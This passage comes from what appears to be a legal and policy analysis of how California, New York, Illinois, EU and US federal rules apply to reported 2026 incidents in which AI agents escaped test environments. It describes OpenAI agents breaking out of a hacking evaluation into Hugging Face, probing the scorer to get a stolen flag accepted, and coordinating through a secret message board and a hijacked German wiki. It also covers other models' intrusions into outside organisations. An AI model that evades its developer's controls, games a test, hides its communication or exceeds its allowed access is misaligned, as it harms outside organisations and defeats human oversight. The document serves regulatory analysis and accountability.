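- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
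- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to a July 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly.

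The conduct in the Hugging Face breach fits this definition, since the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human supervised, but the damage falls far short of it. Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were private code, credentials and the cost of the clean-up, so the three kinds of incident that depend on harm do not apply. The theft of a frontier model's weights is likewise not reportable under those three headings until someone is injured or the theft leads to a catastrophe, even though the thief could misuse the copy for years.

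SB 53 also contains a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it damages property. It appears only in the whistleblower chapter, where it helps determine which employees the law protects, and it does not extend the duty to report.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
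| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
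| First anonymised summary to lawmakers | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The New York entries follow the Assembly version of the amending bill, which the New York State Senate published as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under all three laws, a developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

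New York's "reasonable belief" wording was a late change. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators secured a shorter deadline that starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened.

If the Hugging Face breach had qualified and the deadline had run from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a report would have been due in California by 4 August, twelve days later than under a 72-hour rule. The deadline could also have started earlier, because a model can deceive its developer, which may itself be reportable, without harming any outsider. If it had started on 5 July, when agents were discovered to control OpenAI's package service, the report would have been due by 20 July.

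The report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Adding to the report later is optional. None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that such a report could leave unanswered after the July breach, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected. OpenAI and METR addressed many of these questions in their August reports, but no state law had required either report.

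New York may do better on this point because its new office can write rules, including on what a developer must supply after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. A different California department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but its remit covers who counts as a frontier developer, not what counts as a critical safety incident.

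All three states exempt incident reports from disclosure under their public-records laws. The agencies can share the reports with other parts of government, but those in California and Illinois must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cyber security and public safety.

Only a state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties. A large developer can also be penalized for breaking its own safety framework, which must explain how it responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. A developer could therefore be fined for not following its framework when handling a breach, even if it did not have to report the incident. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's memo, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's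 suspicions. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### Does the deception trigger cover the Hugging Face breach?

With the harm-based kinds of incident ruled out, the breach can qualify only under the provision about deception. Arnold and Llerena examined that provision in July, soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, in a Lawfare article republished by LawAI, a legal research institute. They found it unclear whether the breach met any of the provision's elements, all of which must be present. The August reports by OpenAI and METR make parts of the test easier to apply.

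The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, since the agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked strengthens the case for deception. If they meant to get an improperly obtained flag accepted, they were trying to mislead OpenAI about the result.

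Learning how a check works is different from deceiving it, though, and the agents were not always stealthy. Their traffic knocked out the package service. Their clearest deception was using other people's credentials to enter accounts on outside services, but this deceived those services, and the law counts only deception against the developer.

The agents subverted OpenAI's controls by getting around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. However, the law requires the subversion to be achieved through deception, and the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws. An exploit makes a program do something its operators did not intend, but it need not give anyone a false belief. The agents' improvised message board may be a better example of subversion through deception, since it defeated the isolation OpenAI had intended, though the board could have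 been unapproved without being concealed.

The law also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so that a developer can test a model for deception without reporting every instance the test produces. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on set exercises, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The August reports support their view, since nothing in METR's account suggests that the test was meant to find out whether agents would investigate the scorer. OpenAI also disclosed that agents in training runs had been leaving one another notes since May, outside any evaluation. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards switched off encourages a model to subvert controls. That reading seems weaker, because the exclusion covers deception of the developer, not hacking in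 general.

Arnold and Llerena found the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI models. The breach caused little financial loss and no injury, far short of the mass harm the law describes.

The incident only has to *demonstrate* increased risk; it need not have caused great damage itself. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered and quickly gained administrator-level access. A similar attack on a hospital network or a payment system could be far more destructive. On the other hand, the agents' apparent aim was narrow, and they reached little customer data. The laws also set no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a developer that had already published tests showing that its models could carry out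 such intrusions might argue that the breach demonstrated nothing new.

The case for coverage is therefore stronger than it was in July, but still not secure. A cautious developer would report, but one that decided not to would have a reasonable defence, especially on the question of risk, where the developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

The provision fits the other known cases even less well. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake when they entered the systems of three organisations, so they had no barrier to defeat. A developer may therefore owe a report if its models break out of a sealed environment, but may not owe one if it left the environment open. In the GTG-1002 campaign, humans deceived the model, which is the reverse of what the law describes.

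### What has happened since July

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The article appeared on 9 September, two weeks after the OpenAI and METR reports, but the state may have reached its view before reading them. A court could also disagree with the state.

OpenAI may have sent California a report anyway. The public might never find out, because such reports are exempt from public-records requests and the state's first summary for lawmakers will be anonymised. OpenAI did disclose the breach to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

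*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047, a broader predecessor that the governor vetoed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face breach. However, the passage Engadget quotes covers monitoring and does not mention reporting to the state, so that amendment alone would not necessarily close the gap.

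Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have accepted the original one. The reporting gap still seemed open in November. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author (Ziosi, 2026), lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

### Should the threshold be so high?

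California's legislators meant SB 53 to be modest. The July 2025 committee analysis calls it a "light-touch approach" and narrower than its predecessor. A high reporting threshold limits trivial reports, which could otherwise be numerous. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks, and a state emergency office could easily miss a serious case among thousands of reports of such attempts. Reporting also takes up staff time while a company is trying to contain an incident.

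Another argument is that a company that has to report every alarming result has a reason to test less often or less harshly. Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting, but they warn that a company gains by skipping risk assessments if the reporting duty applies only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

They object to the current threshold mainly because a government hardly needs a report to learn about mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. They also think the deception trigger is backwards, because a developer must settle several contested facts before it owes a report meant to help establish them. The argument that reporting costs too much also seems weak when the report is only a few lines long.

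The worry about trivial reports is a good argument against a rule that covers every attempt to cheat, but a much weaker one against a rule limited to break-ins at real outside organisations. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found only four incidents of that severity, so the narrower rule would probably have produced only a handful of reports from the company.

The worry that reporting rules discourage candid testing is harder to dismiss. Anthropic found its first three incidents because it chose to look for them, and a deadline that starts on discovery favours companies that do not look. Existing laws already have this weakness, and a lower reporting threshold would give companies more to gain from not looking. Confidentiality reduces the problem, as does fining companies for failing to report rather than for the incident itself.

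### Summaries of internal-use risk

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, but in New York developers can use a different schedule only if the receiving office agrees.

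The July test was internal use in the ordinary sense of the phrase, so this duty could have brought the breach to California's attention even if no incident report was due. But the developer only has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not specify what the summary must contain. A company that assessed the breach and judged that risk to be small could cover it in a sentence. A quarterly summary might also arrive long after the victim needed help.

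Few officials will see these summaries. California restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. California and Illinois let their agencies forward incident reports to the federal government, but those provisions do not mention internal-use summaries. New York's provision expressly includes them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the summaries may contain information relevant to national security and states often lack the expertise to act on it.

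### Federal efforts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, Congress had not passed a law to replace the state rules. The Daily Herald reported his complaint that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still described the federal government as grappling with these questions.

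In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

California and New York can each designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that meets the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

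A federal law might not have a wider trigger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a bill called the FRONTIER Act, whose deception trigger also covers only behaviour outside designed evaluations. The bill's strongest powers depend on the same level of catastrophic risk, at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The post also points out that a fall in reported escapes would be hard to interpret, because models might have stopped trying to escape or might have learned to try only when unobserved.

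## What the EU AI Act requires of developers, and the Commission's first cases

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the company had to. That depends on how much harm an incident must cause before the duty arises, and on whether the duty covers unreleased models.

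### Who must report, and what counts

The duty falls on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models based on their capabilities. A provider is a company, wherever it is based, that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. Outside evaluators such as Irregular have no duty under this provision, and a breached organisation's duties come from the GDPR and NIS2.

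Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, the provider must also tell national authorities. The Act does not specify a number of days for "undue delay".

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

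- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition sets no billion-dollar minimum for property damage, unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, and it applies whether or not the model deceived anyone or a human attacker directed the agent. However, the definition is loose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, which has made it hard for companies to build reporting procedures around it.

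### The Code of Practice, and which documents bind

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, supplies the deadlines that the Act lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on incident reporting, and Meta did not sign.

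A law-firm summary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, gives these deadlines for the first report:

| What the incident involved | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

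Under the Code, these periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI was aware of its model's involvement in the Hugging Face breach by 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company does not yet know something, it records the gap and reports what it has. It must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as near misses. The company must keep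 its records for at least five years.

The EU requires much more than California's "short and plain statement", and its requirements would have covered most of what OpenAI published about the breach in August. But they would not have produced anything like METR's account. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU system for not requiring an independent outside investigation.

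The Commission has added two documents of its own. One is a reporting template, published in November 2025. According to act legal, the template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last. The other is a set of guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers, in which the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Only the Act itself binds every provider:

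| Document | What it adds | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | The duty and the definition | Yes |
| Code of Practice | Deadlines, contents, follow-up reports | Only as a commitment by companies that sign it |
| Commission guidelines | Cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents | No |
| Reporting template | A standard form | No |

Although the Code is voluntary, the Commission accepts it as a way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. To fine a signatory for a late report, the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken Article 55. But a company that agreed to report cyber breaches within five days would find it awkward to argue that five weeks was not an undue delay. Meta, whose model broke into another company in a test that became public in August, never made that commitment, so it could make that argument more easily.

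### Does a breach with little damage count?

The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fall under any of the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident. It caused no injuries, no failure of critical infrastructure and, as far as is known, little financial loss. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, concludes that the definition arguably does not cover the breach.

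The best textual argument for coverage concerns fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the GDPR imposes obligations to protect it. If the agents took or viewed personal data, someone may have infringed those obligations. Article 3(49) does not expressly require such an infringement to be serious.

The European Commission suggested a narrower reading in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with a different reporting duty, discussed below, but interprets the same definition. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU Charter on a large scale. Five customer datasets and some search metadata would probably not reach that level.

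A second argument relies on the guidelines and the Code. The Code gives serious cybersecurity breaches their own deadline, separate from those for deaths and for harm to rights or property. That would make little sense if a breach counted only when it also caused one of those other harms. The obvious reply is that neither the Commission nor the Code's drafters can add a fifth kind of harm to a definition that the EU's legislators adopted. A court would not have to follow the guidelines.

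Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, October 2026) that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article for the view that the definition arguably excludes the breach, but that view is hard to reconcile with the article's stated conclusion.

The case for reporting seems fairly strong when a company that signed the Code has an intrusion as deep as the one at Hugging Face, but much weaker when the agents broke nothing. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways nobody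 intended. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before the company commented publicly.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the wiki meets no part of the definition. He suggests two reasons a company might report such an event anyway. First, signatories of the Code recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing one less risky. Second, OpenAI had just promised better disclosure, so reading the law narrowly would have looked bad.

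Hennis also points out that the Code sets a lower threshold for what companies must pay attention to internally. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. The wiki would plausibly count as a near miss. The Code's monitoring methods include watching public forums for signs of how people are using a model, and this might have turned up thousands of posts by agents before the researchers found them.

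### Does the duty cover a model that the developer never released?

Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an internal research model that OpenAI never released. The Act is largely a product law, and many of its duties begin when a company places something on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made this point in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and said experts had not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers while a developer is still testing a model.

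Developers have two good arguments that the Act does not apply before a model's release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before their release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Four members of the European Parliament have said that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a report from the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator on the Act, which makes his view harder to dismiss. However, the four were also campaigning for new liability rules, and a gap in the existing law helped their case.

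The Commission rejects that reading, and parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The preamble states that a provider should report if the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even if a company uses them only internally. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

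Commission officials have given three accounts of when the law applies, and they do not quite match. In September the Commission told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In early October its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Later that month an unnamed official told the Italian site Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

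Under the September version, a developer must manage a model's risks while still training it, and the Commission could act on a badly contained test before anything went wrong. Under the official's version, the Commission has to wait for an escape. Waiting works tolerably well for a duty to report incidents, since there is usually nothing to report before then, but badly for a duty to prevent them, because a company cannot secure a test after its agents have reached someone else's servers.

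The official's test also has no obvious source in the Act. Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. A better argument might be that breaking into another company is not a testing activity, whatever the agents were doing when they started. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to the first court fights over the Act, which seems likely if the Commission ever fines a company based on that reading.

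The Commission may be able to avoid the problem in the Hugging Face case because some of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not an internal research model. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by July, the duty to report applied to that model's part in the breach, and a report that left out the other model would have made little sense. The Commission would not have this option with the Anthropic research model behind one of the three intrusions the company disclosed in July. In such a case, a developer could argue that the Act does not apply, even though the intrusion would look much the same to the victim.

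### From private briefings to binding questions

According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), officials said at a briefing on 31 July that the Commission had learned of both companies' July incidents before the public did. OpenAI must therefore have made contact by 21 July and Anthropic by 30 July. If that first contact counts as a report, OpenAI was well within the Code's five days. Anthropic discovered its incidents on 23 and 24 July, so its five days ended on 28 or 29 July, but the officials did not say which day it made contact. They also left open whether they would follow up "more formally".

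The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August, a year after they took effect. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people for the work, and by October it had around 125 staff. Benifei told AFP that this was nowhere near enough.

The Commission can now take several steps, which become more intrusive:

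- Under Article 91, it can send a provider a binding request for documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, for instance if the provider's answers are insufficient.
- It can order corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

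The Commission can fine developers for breaching their duties and for giving it incomplete or misleading answers. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. A company might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before 2 August 2026. That argument could protect OpenAI and Anthropic over the July intrusions, but it would be less convincing if a report was still missing in September.

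The Commission used Article 91 for the first time on 29 August. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. One, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered how companies secure their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Regnier confirmed the requests on 1 September and added that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

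In the next case, that of the German wiki, Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to Hennis. He said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company intends to do, but he would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders would need that date to judge whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay, since the agents had used the wiki in the spring and the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

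Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that it did not. It cites an earlier Euractiv article whose headline contains the same "tick-box" remark, so the conflicting accounts may come from a single statement by Regnier. One outlet may have misunderstood which incident he meant. TNW's account is probably more reliable, because it is based on Reuters, which attributed the confirmation to Regnier by name.

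Euractiv's main story was about another incident, which independent researchers had reported on 11 September. They said that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

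The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems accepted no new registrations for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, but does not say how many of the files came from OpenAI's agents. If the agents caused most of that disruption, the incident did more visible damage to outsiders than the wiki incident did. OpenAI nevertheless seems to have reported only the wiki incident. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident too. Euractiv is more careful, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

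On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Its members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The panel could become important later, because a formal alert from it is one of the grounds on which the Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92. Around 9 October, press reports, including AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests.

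On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her as saying that the companies had sent incident reports but that these did not give the full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. More than three months after OpenAI's first disclosure, the informal contacts had evidently not answered some basic questions.

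### Is a formal investigation open?

Several publications say that the Commission has opened an investigation. Euronews reported on 14 October 2026 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen had confirmed at a summit in Dublin that there was an investigation. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

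Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon suggest instead that no formal investigation had begun. Asked what might follow, she said that the first steps are always requests for information and that it is also possible to open investigations. She would hardly have said this if a formal investigation had been under way for a month. Fischer and Presta wrote three weeks after she spoke, but their source is the Euronews article of 14 October, so they offer no evidence of a later decision. Punto Informatico describes only a request for information, on the same subjects as the August requests.

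The disagreement is probably about what counts as an investigation. The Commission is investigating in the ordinary sense, since it is asking two companies binding questions and can fine them for misleading answers. According to the commissioner in charge, it had not opened a formal investigation by 9 November, and there is no public record of one since. It has announced no Article 92 evaluation, corrective order or fine over any of these incidents.

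In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expects more corrective orders than large fines under the AI Act in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but warned Soares that a provider can say it has shut a model down and moved to another. A market ban would have even less effect on a research model that was never for sale. Pandit suggested requirements aimed at the tests themselves, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, given how much Europe depends on their technology.

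The Act gives a breached organisation little help in getting the Commission to act. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Only companies that build their own AI systems on the provider's model can use the separate channel for those complaints. An anonymous whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to the provider, such as its engineers. A company outside these groups that suspects another firm's agent of breaking into its systems can still write to the AI Office, but it has no formal procedure to rely on.

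### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act contains a second duty to report serious incidents, separate from the one in Article 55. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, those with sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, and not usually to the AI Office. According to the law firm Freshfields, they have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, and two days in the most urgent cases.

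Article 73 has no practical effect yet. The European Commission had expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. It did not postpone Article 55, so an agent's escape from a test this year could trigger a duty under Article 55 but not under Article 73. Once the rules apply, Article 73 could matter if, for example, an agent managing a power grid interfered with systems it had no permission to access.

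*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one harmful event, a criticism that bears on the Hugging Face breach. Harm can also come from several AI systems reacting to one another. The paper's example is pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. Harm can also build up from many small steps. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers split their operation into tasks that looked innocent one at a time, and the paper argues that such a campaign would not clearly be reportable under the draft. It calls for the guidance to recognise both patterns and to give outsiders, such as researchers and users, a way to report.

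The July breach supports part of this criticism. About 700 agents took part and shared what they found, so under a rule based on a single malfunction, it would be hard to identify which agent's action was the incident. It was still clear who should report, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. That would be harder to decide if agents from two developers had worked together, with one finding a password and the other using it. Each company could then honestly say that its own agent had done only half of the damage. The Code of Practice partly addresses large groups of agents under Article 55, because a developer can combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It does not resolve cases involving agents from different companies, since each developer reports only what it knows about its own model.

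## Which US federal authorities respond, investigate and prosecute

Several US agencies share the response to a cyber breach. One helps the victim, another pursues the intruder, and regulators check whether the companies they supervise have broken any rules. This division of work rests on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal or a foreign spy. When an AI agent breaks in without being instructed to, the company best able to explain the breach may be a well-known American developer, and no federal law clearly requires it to report what it knows.

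### The division of labour

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, separates "asset response", which means helping the victim secure its systems and finding others at risk, from "threat response", which means gathering evidence and pursuing the intruder. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, now through CISA, and the Justice Department leads threat response through the FBI. Whichever agency hears of an incident first should alert the others, so a victim can contact either CISA or the FBI first. If an incident is likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a joint coordination group. The known damage at Hugging Face probably falls short of that threshold.

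| Authority | Task | What it can compel | What depends on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Helps the victim and warns others | Security measures at federal civilian agencies; subscriber details from internet providers, to trace the owners of vulnerable critical-infrastructure devices | Access to a private victim's systems; nearly everything from a developer |
| FBI and Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute | Records and testimony through a grand jury; searches under a court warrant | Early reports from victims; informal interviews |
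| Sector regulators | Supervise banks, hospitals, pipelines and others | Incident reports and inspections in their own sector | Information from companies outside the sector |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Protects investors | Disclosure of material incidents by listed companies; documents and testimony in an investigation | News of incidents that a company considers immaterial |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Polices unfair and deceptive business practices | Documents, testimony and written answers | News of most incidents |

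CISA has the least power over a developer. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, CISA will be able to subpoena covered organisations that fail to report. A developer might then have to report a compromise of its own servers, but the statute does not require it to report what its agents did to someone else's servers.

The FBI can get a warrant to search a developer's logs, but it first needs a reason to connect that developer with the breach. Until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, investigators would have had to trace them through the outside services they had used, and a company nobody had publicly named held the best evidence.

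The SEC's incident rule covers only companies with listed shares, but the agency's anti-fraud powers extend to private companies that sell shares. An unlisted developer could therefore face an SEC investigation if it misled investors about the security of its tests. Banks must notify their federal regulator of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. A regulator would therefore learn quickly of an agent's attack on a bank, but the duty to report falls on the bank rather than the agent's developer.

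Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. They cite Google, which waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The two months presumably start from when Google found out, since the intrusions happened in May.

Actively concealing an incident carries more legal risk than failing to report it. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony. He had disguised a payment to hackers as a reward for reporting a software flaw. The charge of concealing a felony requires an underlying felony, which may not exist if no human intended the intrusion. Obstruction does not require one, so developers could face that charge if they obstruct any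 of the several investigations now open.

### What the authorities did after July 2026

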